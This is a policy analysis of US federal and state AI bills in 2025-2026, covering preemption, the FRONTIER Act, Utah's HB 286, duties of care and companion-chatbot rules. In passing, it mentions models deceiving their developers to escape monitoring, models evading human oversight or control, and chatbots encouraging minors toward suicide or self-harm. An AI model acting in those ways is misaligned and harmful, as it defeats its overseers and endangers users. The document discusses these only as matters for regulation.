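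The federal rules closely followed those of the states. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they used only internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have had to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois set a general limit of 72 hours. The draft's definition of an incident also left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover.

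The draft was stronger in other respects. It dropped the requirement that a catastrophe arise from a single incident, so it could have covered damage that accumulated over several attacks. Large developers would have needed an audit every six months by a federally licensed firm. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have supervised the auditors, written rules for them and received $100 million a year.

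In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers these powers the most valuable part of the draft. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a short, general plan, as Bullock says xAI has done, and California has little power to demand a better one. Federal officials could have set a minimum standard. Illinois requires outside audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, which encourages auditors to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have revoked the licence of an auditor that did so.

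Bullock also sees a longer-term benefit, because the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, and it cannot build a competent regulator in a few days. But the draft did not make clear what CAISI could do if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it would have given employees no federal protection for reporting a grave danger that broke no law.

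The preemption clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but not general laws or laws on how companies offer and use AI products. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office accepted that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and named two California transparency laws that the clause would wholly or partly override. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

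The draft's effect on child-safety laws was less clear. A rule requiring chatbots to give suicidal users a hotline number would probably have survived, because it applies after release. But the draft's definition of development included evaluating a model against safety thresholds before release. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed three months later, requires companies to assess a children's chatbot before releasing it. A company could have argued that this regulated development, and California could have replied that it was regulating a finished product. Nobody can be sure who would have won, because no earlier preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating".

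That uncertainty helps explain why child-safety advocates opposed a bill about frontier models. Bullock thought many would drop their opposition if the sponsors made clear that the bill overrode only the frontier laws. AI safety groups also objected. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would keep states from responding to new dangers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but pointed out that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

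According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, even though three Democrats had helped release it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also lists industry groups and labour organisations among the opponents.

For catastrophic risk, this was still a much better offer than the White House trade, because Congress would have replaced the state frontier laws with something. Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed its preemption.

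### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the override of state law in July 2026, when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the new clause would override state law only on the catastrophic-risk matters that the bill regulates. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing.

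Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill. So the sponsors gained support by exempting child safety and other consumer subjects, while state laws on frontier AI remained the main target of preemption. Exempting child-safety laws tends to produce this outcome, but this bill also offered federal frontier rules in return.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. In the meantime, Illinois could not enforce its own law's requirement for outside evaluations. Preemption would also be permanent, because the sponsors had dropped the three-year limit along with the broader wording. The group feared that a court might extend the preemption clause to laws on AI risks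 to patients and consumers.

ARI also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) already included this idea, defining acceptable risk mitigation partly by a model's anticipated benefits. But the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt deployment, which SB 53 does not. Overriding SB 53 would therefore be a smaller loss if the federal power worked.

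The sponsors defended a single standard as a way to avoid 50 different sets of rules. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, added that the bill would apply only to the few companies that spend heavily on the most advanced models. That weakens the case for preemption in one respect, because small companies have the most trouble following many state laws, while the frontier statutes already place their main duties on large developers, which can afford lawyers.

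### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Senators were discussing another version in September. Their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

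In November three House members published an outline with no such trade. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and give the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

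| Proposal | State frontier laws | Federal frontier rules | State child-safety laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, 2025 | Paused for five years, through funding conditions | None | Exempt if they passed the burden test | Dead since July 2025 |
| White House trade, 2026 | At risk for three years | None reported | Some protection promised, details unclear | Not enacted |
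| Great American AI Act draft | Overridden for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Probably safe unless they regulated development | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Overridden with no end date | Similar, with a way to halt deployment | Left to the states | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Kept | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency power to stop a model | Left to the states | Outline only |

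A bill that overrides the state frontier laws without replacing them will be harder to pass from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But Trump can veto a bill that keeps those laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects this divided government to favour lighter regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result, but Trump's veto constrains Democrats regardless of Cato's views. If Trump insisted on preemption, Democrats would have to choose between something like the FRONTIER Act and no federal law.

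State politics will affect that choice. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. If some of those states pass frontier laws, AI companies will have more reason to want preemption, and Democrats in Congress may be able to demand stronger federal rules in exchange.

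## Bills that combine child protection with rules for frontier models

While Congress argued over which state laws to override, legislators in at least four states tried to pass bills that combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk. Such bills are the most direct test of whether support for child safety can help pass rules for frontier models, because legislators have to accept both or neither. None of the four bills became law. Utah's HB 286 drew the most attention because the White House intervened against it.

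### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill would have applied to companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties would have applied only to those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. California's SB 53 uses essentially the same thresholds, and much of the rest of HB 286 resembles it, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out.

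The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required each large developer to write, publish and follow a public safety plan. The plan had to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It also had to cover models used only internally, including the risk that one might get around human oversight.

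A developer with a popular chatbot would also have needed a child protection plan. It would have had the same format but addressed the danger that the chatbot might injure a minor or cause them severe emotional distress.

| Part of the bill | Catastrophic risk, following SB 53 | Added for children |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers whose own chatbot has at least a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors |
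| Published plan | How the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks | How the company finds and reduces risks to minors |
| Before release | Summary of risk assessments for a new frontier model | Summary of risk assessments for a new model inside the chatbot |
| Incidents to report | Stolen model weights, mass harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer | Chatbot behaviour that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly harming a minor |
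| Internal use | Report to the state every three months | None |

The bill's provisions on children would have required a company to decide how to handle risks to them, publish that decision and follow it, much as SB 53 requires developers to do for weapons. They contained few specific protections, and did not ban romantic conversations or require parental controls or crisis-line referrals for suicidal teenagers.

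The revenue threshold also limited which children the bill could help. OpenAI would have needed a plan for ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used. Character Technologies, whose chatbot Sewell Setzer used, was almost certainly too small to count as a large frontier developer. A legislator writing only about children would probably not have chosen that threshold, which suggests that the bill started from a law on frontier models.

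Developers would have had 15 days to report a child-safety or catastrophic-risk incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If a catastrophic-risk incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers would also have had to alert the police or another safety agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline did not cover child-safety incidents, so a company that discovered its chatbot was encouraging a teenager's suicide could have waited 15 days to tell the state.

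The bill let employees report threats to public safety or to the health of a minor. It required large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill denied this protection to anyone who knowingly or recklessly made false statements.

The bill capped fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) gives the same figures. PYMNTS reports the maximum as $1 million, while a news report in the Deseret News (2026) puts it at $3 million. The bill was stricter on fines than SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general could seek the penalties, but the bill expressly preserved other legal remedies, and families could still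 have sued under existing law.

HB 286 would have required companies to assess unreleased models for dangerous capabilities and keep the state informed. Like SB 53, it gave officials no power to block a release. If it had passed, child safety would have helped get a substantive law on frontier models through a Republican legislature.

### How the bill stalled

Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, worried in KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (January 2026) that HB 286 would influence how companies build future models, whereas Utah had previously regulated only the effects of existing ones. He also thought it might conflict with President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. The House committee that heard the bill approved it on January 27 by eight votes to none, with two members absent.

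Fiefia presented the bill to the full House on February 5. According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, he told members about a teenager named Adam who had died after using a chatbot. He said the developer had rushed out the product to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. The details match the Raine family's allegations against OpenAI, which Fiefia stated as fact although no court had ruled on them.

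HB 286 would have made it illegal for a large developer to break either of its published safety plans. Fiefia could use one boy's death to argue for the bill without misdescribing it, even though the same rule would also have applied to precautions against biological weapons.

The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for postponing it. The legislative record compiled in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the postponement to February 5, a week before the White House memo of February 12, so the memo cannot have caused it. Utah Public Radio, however, places the postponement a few days after the White House announced its opposition.

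Private pressure from White House officials might have led the House to postpone the vote. Soon after the memo, Axios reported that the officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and a source told Axios that they had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Those conversations may have begun before the postponement, though Cullimore had objected even earlier.

The White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no reason. The memo does not show whether the administration objected to the frontier rules, the children's rules or any state AI law of this type.

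Supporters of the bill accused the White House of breaking its word, because Trump's order had made an exception for child-safety laws. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) said the administration had "abruptly reneged" on a compromise with Republican states. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the memo as an attack on efforts to protect young people online. But the exception never covered catastrophic risk, so the administration could have opposed the bill's frontier-model rules without breaking its word. Its refusal to suggest amendments is harder to reconcile with a wish to protect child-safety laws, because deleting those rules was an obvious amendment.

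At a conference in Washington a week after the memo, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, criticised federal interference in state AI policy, as KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports. In early March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

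Nine parents also asked Utah's leaders to reconsider. One of them, Jennie DeSerio, blames TikTok's recommendations for the suicide of her son Mason. HB 286's rules for children would have covered only chatbots, but DeSerio supported the bill because she expected AI companies to repeat what social media companies had done.

House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News on March 2 that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" and would probably not get a vote. The bill died in the House on March 6, the last day of the session.

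### Utah's companion chatbot bill

Fiefia had a second AI bill that session, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots. It would have barred them from encouraging suicide or self-harm, required them to refer users in crisis to help, and required them to remind minors regularly that they were talking to a machine. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, describes a version with hourly reminders. The final version, summarised by the Better Utah Institute, had reminders every three hours and let parents set time limits or turn the chatbot off.

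The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on February 20, eight days after the White House memo about the other bill. Schultz had promised to move it forward, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate.

The two bills are unusually easy to compare because they had the same House sponsor, went through the same chamber in the same weeks, and both included protections for children. House leaders backed the narrow bill and held back the broad one, citing concerns about its frontier provisions. Schultz mentioned national security, and Cullimore objected to regulating how companies develop AI. In the Utah House, at least, the combined bill seems to have lost more support over its frontier provisions than it gained from its protections for children.

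The narrow chatbot bill, which left out the frontier rules, passed the House but also failed in the Senate. The vote on March 5 was 12 to 15, three short of the majority it needed. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) quotes Cox saying that legislators could work on it and pass it the next year. By then he was also saying that he broadly agreed with the federal government about not stifling AI development.

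The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the bill's contents from that of White House opposition, because the administration publicly attacked only HB 286. No one introduced a bill with only the frontier-model provisions. Such a bill might have lost in committee, which would mean that the children's provisions helped HB 286, but not enough for it to pass.

### Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee

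Illinois allows a closer comparison between a combined bill and a frontier-only one, because Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, sponsored both. She filed the combined bill, SB 3261, in February 2026, and the frontier-only bill was SB 3312. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as SB 3261 was titled, shares many definitions with Utah's bill but goes further. It would have forbidden large developers to use or release a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and required a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed their safety plans.

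SB 3261 would have extended the children's rules to chatbot companies with as little as $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, including some that sell companion apps but do not train frontier models. These companies would have faced fines of up to $50,000 per violation but no audits. A frontier developer that broke the ban on dangerous models would have faced a fine of up to $1 million, a weak deterrent for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

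The combined bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18. By the end of the month it had seven co-sponsors, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). But Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier law. Its title is the same as that of Edly-Allen's frontier-only bill and has no reference to children. She argued for SB 315 by saying the state should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", the Illinois Senate Democrats reported. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reports, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The same legislative package dealt with child safety separately.

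One likely reason for dropping the combined version is that Illinois wanted to match the California and New York laws. Developers find it easier to comply with similar laws, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three now amount to a national standard in practice. A chapter on chatbots and children would have made the Illinois law differ from the other two. Legislators who wanted frontier rules also did not need child safety to win over their colleagues, since SB 315 passed with only five votes against it.

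Nebraska did the reverse and passed only the children's part. Its combined bill, LB 1083, used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as Utah's and also covered harm to children from chatbots. LegiPlex's *Nebraska 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) lists it as having failed on April 17. The session was ending and other bills were still becoming law that day, so LB 1083 probably ran out of time rather than losing a vote. A week earlier, the legislature had passed a narrower chatbot law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, by attaching it to a bill on agricultural data.

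Tennessee's combined bill got furthest. Citizen Portal reports that Jason Zachary, its Republican sponsor in the House, told a committee that it addressed both catastrophic risks from frontier models and the dangers chatbots pose to minors. The House passed his bill 94–0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

That vote is not strong evidence for combined bills, because it is unclear what the House voted for. By then the White House had become involved again, this time by asking for changes. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supports such bills, told a state advisory council that legislators had incorporated the administration's feedback. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that the narrowed bill still has rules on catastrophic risk, but with a tighter definition and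 public summaries instead of fuller disclosure.

Citizen Portal's summary of an earlier Senate committee meeting, *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), gives a different account. It reports that the committee reduced the Senate version to child-safety duties for large consumer chatbots. The Senate sponsor, Ken Yager, said that the White House had suggested narrowing the bill. The summary is machine-written and may contain mistakes, but it quotes Yager describing the bill as being only about protecting "our children". If the summary is right, the sponsors gave up the rules for frontier models to satisfy the administration. The bill the House voted on may or may not have still contained those rules.

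The bill failed despite the concessions. The Senate committee had approved it 6–3, but the full Senate returned it to another committee on April 15, the day before the House vote, and it was still there when the session ended. On the session's final day, Zachary accused senators of giving in to lobbyists over a related bill, which would have made it a felony to train AI to encourage suicide or homicide until legislators reduced it to a study. The Center Square's *School choice, immigration bills mark session's last day* reports that Senator Adam Lowe rejected the accusation.

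| State | Combined bill | What happened to it | Separate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | Postponed in the House, died March 6 | Chatbot bill passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Illinois | SB 3261 | In a subcommittee in February, not enacted | Frontier law enacted in July |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Failed April 17 | Chatbot act passed inside a farm-data bill |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 and SB 2171 | Passed the House 94–0, died in the Senate | AI and suicide bill reduced to a study |

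### How California and New York passed frontier laws alone

California and New York also passed separate laws on frontier models and chatbots. Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier model law, in September 2025, two weeks before he signed the chatbot law SB 243. New York's AI companion law was already in force when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier model law, that December. There was plenty of public concern about children and chatbots in both states, but neither used it to help pass its frontier bill.

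SB 53 became law without any provisions for children. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, won Governor Newsom's signature by asking less of developers than he had in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and they recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener drafted SB 53 along those lines and dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

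The RAISE Act also became milder. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits. The final New York law sets the same maximum fines as HB 286, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

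The three frontier laws passed without being combined with child-safety measures, and all four combined bills failed. That record makes combined bills look worse than they are. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, which passed the frontier laws. Three of the combined bills were introduced in Republican-dominated states, where sponsors had to overcome both the party's suspicion of regulation and a Republican president's opposition. Sponsors probably added child-safety measures because they expected a frontier bill to struggle on its own.

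That objection does not apply to the Illinois case, but the case shows only that a frontier bill can pass easily by itself in a friendly legislature. The evidence on whether child-safety provisions can get one through an unfriendly legislature comes from Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where they had not done so by December 2026.

### Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

The nearest federal equivalent is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released as a discussion draft in March 2026. It combined KOSA and a duty of care for AI developers with rules on advanced AI. Large frontier developers would have had to adopt protocols for managing catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Energy would have run a programme to evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. The draft also covered digital copies of performers,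 liability for defective AI products and political bias.

The frontier and child-safety parts of Blackburn's draft have different regulators and different definitions of harm. They do not depend on each other, so a negotiator could delete the frontier part and leave KOSA unchanged. Separating the two subjects in HB 286 would have taken more work, because they shared one set of penalties and one reporting office.

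Blackburn's draft also treated state laws on the two subjects differently. It would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so federal rules would have replaced SB 53, as under the FRONTIER Act. But PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) reports that state attorneys general could still have enforced child-protection measures and held developers liable for dangerous products.

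Blackburn promoted the draft mainly for provisions outside its frontier chapter. When she listed its benefits in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she put protecting children "first and foremost", followed by creators' rights, the local costs of AI development and viewpoint diversity. She did not list catastrophic risk. The supporters she named included the recording and film industries' trade associations and child-safety advocates. This may have been good politics, but it makes support for the draft weak evidence of support for its frontier chapter.

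In *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026), Blackburn said that Trump had asked her to write her draft and that she expected it to be "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". House Republican leaders had instead endorsed the White House framework. Nathan Leamer, who campaigns for AI innovation, dismissed the draft as a version of that framework built around "name, image, and likeness", meaning the interests of Nashville's performers.

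By June, Blackburn was negotiating the White House trade, and its reported terms included KOSA and the protections for performers but not her rules for frontier developers. Reports of private talks may be incomplete, but the parts with organised supporters had survived three months of bargaining, and there was no sign of the part on catastrophic risk.

### The charge that child safety is a disguise

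Schultz's remark that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" was a milder form of the complaint that sponsors use child protection as cover for rules on frontier AI. NetChoice, a technology trade group, criticized the Tennessee bill's requirements for safety plans and quarterly reports as regulation of AI development. The White House framework says that states should not regulate AI development.

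The complaint has some merit, because publicity for these bills often mentioned only children, although the bills also dealt with nuclear weapons. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) describes HB 286 as a way to make companies think about how their products affect young users, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a kids' AI safety bill. The *Memphis Flyer* introduced Tennessee's bill as a child-safety measure.

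Groups concerned with advanced AI also did some of the campaigning. The Secure AI Project and Encode AI commissioned a January poll of Utah voters that found large majorities in favor of every component of HB 286. The Secure AI Project's analyst later spoke in favor of the Tennessee bill. The Utah, Illinois and Nebraska bills share long passages of wording, which suggests that their drafters worked from a common text. Shared wording also links the chatbot bills Google supported, but it does not identify the author in either case.

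The sponsors were largely open about what the bills covered, which was clear from the first page of each. Three of the four titles referred to public safety or risk management, and the opening lines of HB 286 state that it concerns frontier models. Zachary named both the dangers to children and the dangers from frontier models in committee. The Deseret News opinion article defended HB 286 on both grounds, citing the deaths of Setzer and Raine and the possibility of an AI system that nobody controls.

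Fiefia answered that both halves of the bill require the same thing of companies. "Just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe," he told the committee. He said companies should then do the same for the public and report any incident. This is a fair summary of the bill. A company rushing to release a product may neglect tests for both child safety and public safety, and a rule that makes it keep its promises helps with both.

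His claim, reported by Cabrera, that the bill would not touch on development was less well founded. HB 286 did not tell companies how to train a model or design an algorithm, but a developer that built a powerful model and never released it would still have had to protect it from theft, assess its dangers and report on them to Utah every three months. Cullimore and NetChoice had these duties in mind, and the children's half of the bill contained nothing equivalent.

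## The duty of care, from social media to catastrophic risk

None of the four combined bills became law, but legislators can also borrow a legal device from child-safety law for a separate bill on frontier AI. The most important candidate is the duty of care. KOSA would impose one on social media platforms, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose one on AI developers. In September 2026, three senators discussed a third, which would have required frontier model developers to guard against catastrophes.

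The duty of care comes from negligence law, which requires a shop to mop up a wet floor or put out a sign even if no statute mentions wet floors. The duty appeals to legislators because it covers dangers they did not think to list, and companies often dislike it for the same reason.

### The duty in the Kids Online Safety Act

The Senate's KOSA, as introduced in May 2025, would require platforms to take "reasonable care" when they build and introduce design features, so as to prevent or reduce certain harms to young users. The duty would apply only if a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it.

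The bill defines a design feature as one that encourages minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively. Its examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, personalised features, in-game purchases and filters that alter a user's appearance. The listed harms are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if a doctor could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use
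- compulsive use itself
- physical violence and severe harassment
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

A platform would not have to stop a teenager from deliberately searching for content, and the government could not base enforcement of the duty on the viewpoints users express. Only the FTC could enforce the duty, although state attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill.

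The FTC could act before a child is hurt, because a platform would break the law by failing to take care. But the bill does not require platforms to get features approved before launch, so the commission would usually learn about a dangerous feature from complaints, leaked documents or injuries.

Bereaved parents regard the duty as the core of the bill. In July 2026 the group Parents SOS asked the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee to keep it unchanged (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

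### Duties of care for AI products

Blackburn's draft would apply a similar duty to AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), adds that the duty would extend to companies that deploy AI and would require them to prevent foreseeable harm. A chatbot developer could therefore be responsible for what its product does to users, while KOSA mainly covers features that keep minors on a platform.

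The firm also thinks the draft would move AI regulation towards product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective goods such as cars and medicines. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley had proposed this more directly in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court.

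Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable for a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. In a typical design case, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. The bill would protect adults as well as children, and states could pass stronger laws.

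The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine already rely on similar claims under state law. A federal statute would mainly settle whether software counts as a product, a question on which courts have disagreed.

In the same week, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), it would require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. Hawley thus proposed both lawsuits for defective AI products and government testing of the most advanced systems.

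### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft

The proposal for frontier developers came from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They never published a text, so most of what is known about the proposal comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would have required companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

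Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) explained how the duty might work. The commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

This would have given the federal government much more power than SB 53 gives California. But federal law would have overridden the state laws on the same risks, so a weak definition of reasonable care could have left the public less protected in some respects. KOSA, by contrast, lets states impose stricter rules.

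The talks moved quickly at first. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week and that AI companies and advocates were already commenting on the draft. The bill was the only proposal thought to have a chance before 2027.

Senator Maria Cantwell had publicly raised concerns the day before. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) describes a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Stan notes that the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests.

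Time was also short. When the first details appeared, the House planned to meet for only one more week before the November election, and the Senate for three. Cruz had cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August recess so that he could concentrate on child-safety bills. On September 14, President Trump said existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

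In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote that by September 16 Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the election. Cruz confirmed at the end of the month that the parties had no agreement. He told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to happen in the "lame duck" session between the election and January.

The senators may have come close again after that. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), a second-hand account of Punchbowl's reporting, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The account does not explain why one company's objections were enough to delay the bill.

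There was no public sign of a bill by early December. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar has a long list of campaign promises* (2026) reports that Klobuchar won the Minnesota governorship in November and takes office in January. The talks will therefore lose their leading Democrat, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate.

Parts of the idea may survive. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. He would also make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

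### Whether the frontier duty came from child-safety law

Blackburn sponsored KOSA and put its duty of care in the same draft as her AI duty, so one very likely influenced the other.

No published source shows that the negotiators in the September talks took the phrase "duty of care" from KOSA. Only the timing and the resemblance between the two duties suggest a link. Cruz's committee had approved KOSA, which includes a duty of care, five weeks before the first reports of a similar duty for frontier developers, so the negotiators knew the phrase well.

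They could easily have found the duty of care elsewhere. As amended in August 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Negligence law is also much older than either bill. Frontier legislation already uses foreseeability too. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act covers only foreseeable catastrophic risks, as SB 53 does.

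Even if the negotiators did not copy KOSA, years of debate about it may have made a duty of care seem more normal to senators. Opponents also learned from that debate how to attack such a duty.

### One product under the different duties

Suppose a social network adds a chatbot built on its newest frontier model. Before release, its testers find that the model's safeguards weaken in very long conversations. The chatbot could then encourage a depressed 15-year-old to self-harm, or help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The table shows how three of the proposals might deal with this flaw.

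| Question | KOSA | AI LEAD Act | September Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company foresee? | That features such as notifications could contribute to compulsive use or suicidal behaviour | That the chatbot could injure people | That the model could contribute to a catastrophe |
| What might count as reasonable care? | No late-night notifications for minors, and limits on long sessions | A safer design, such as ending a conversation before the safeguards weaken | Tests for help with weapons, and a fix before release |
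| Who proves it? | The FTC proves a lack of care | The person suing proves a defect and the injury it caused | The company shows its precautions when the commerce secretary asks |
| When? | After launch, usually once problems appear | After an injury | Potentially before release |

Blackburn's AI duty would cover the teenager more clearly than KOSA does, because it concerns the product's own behaviour. Under KOSA, the company could argue that its notifications were harmless and that the chatbot's words are not a design feature.

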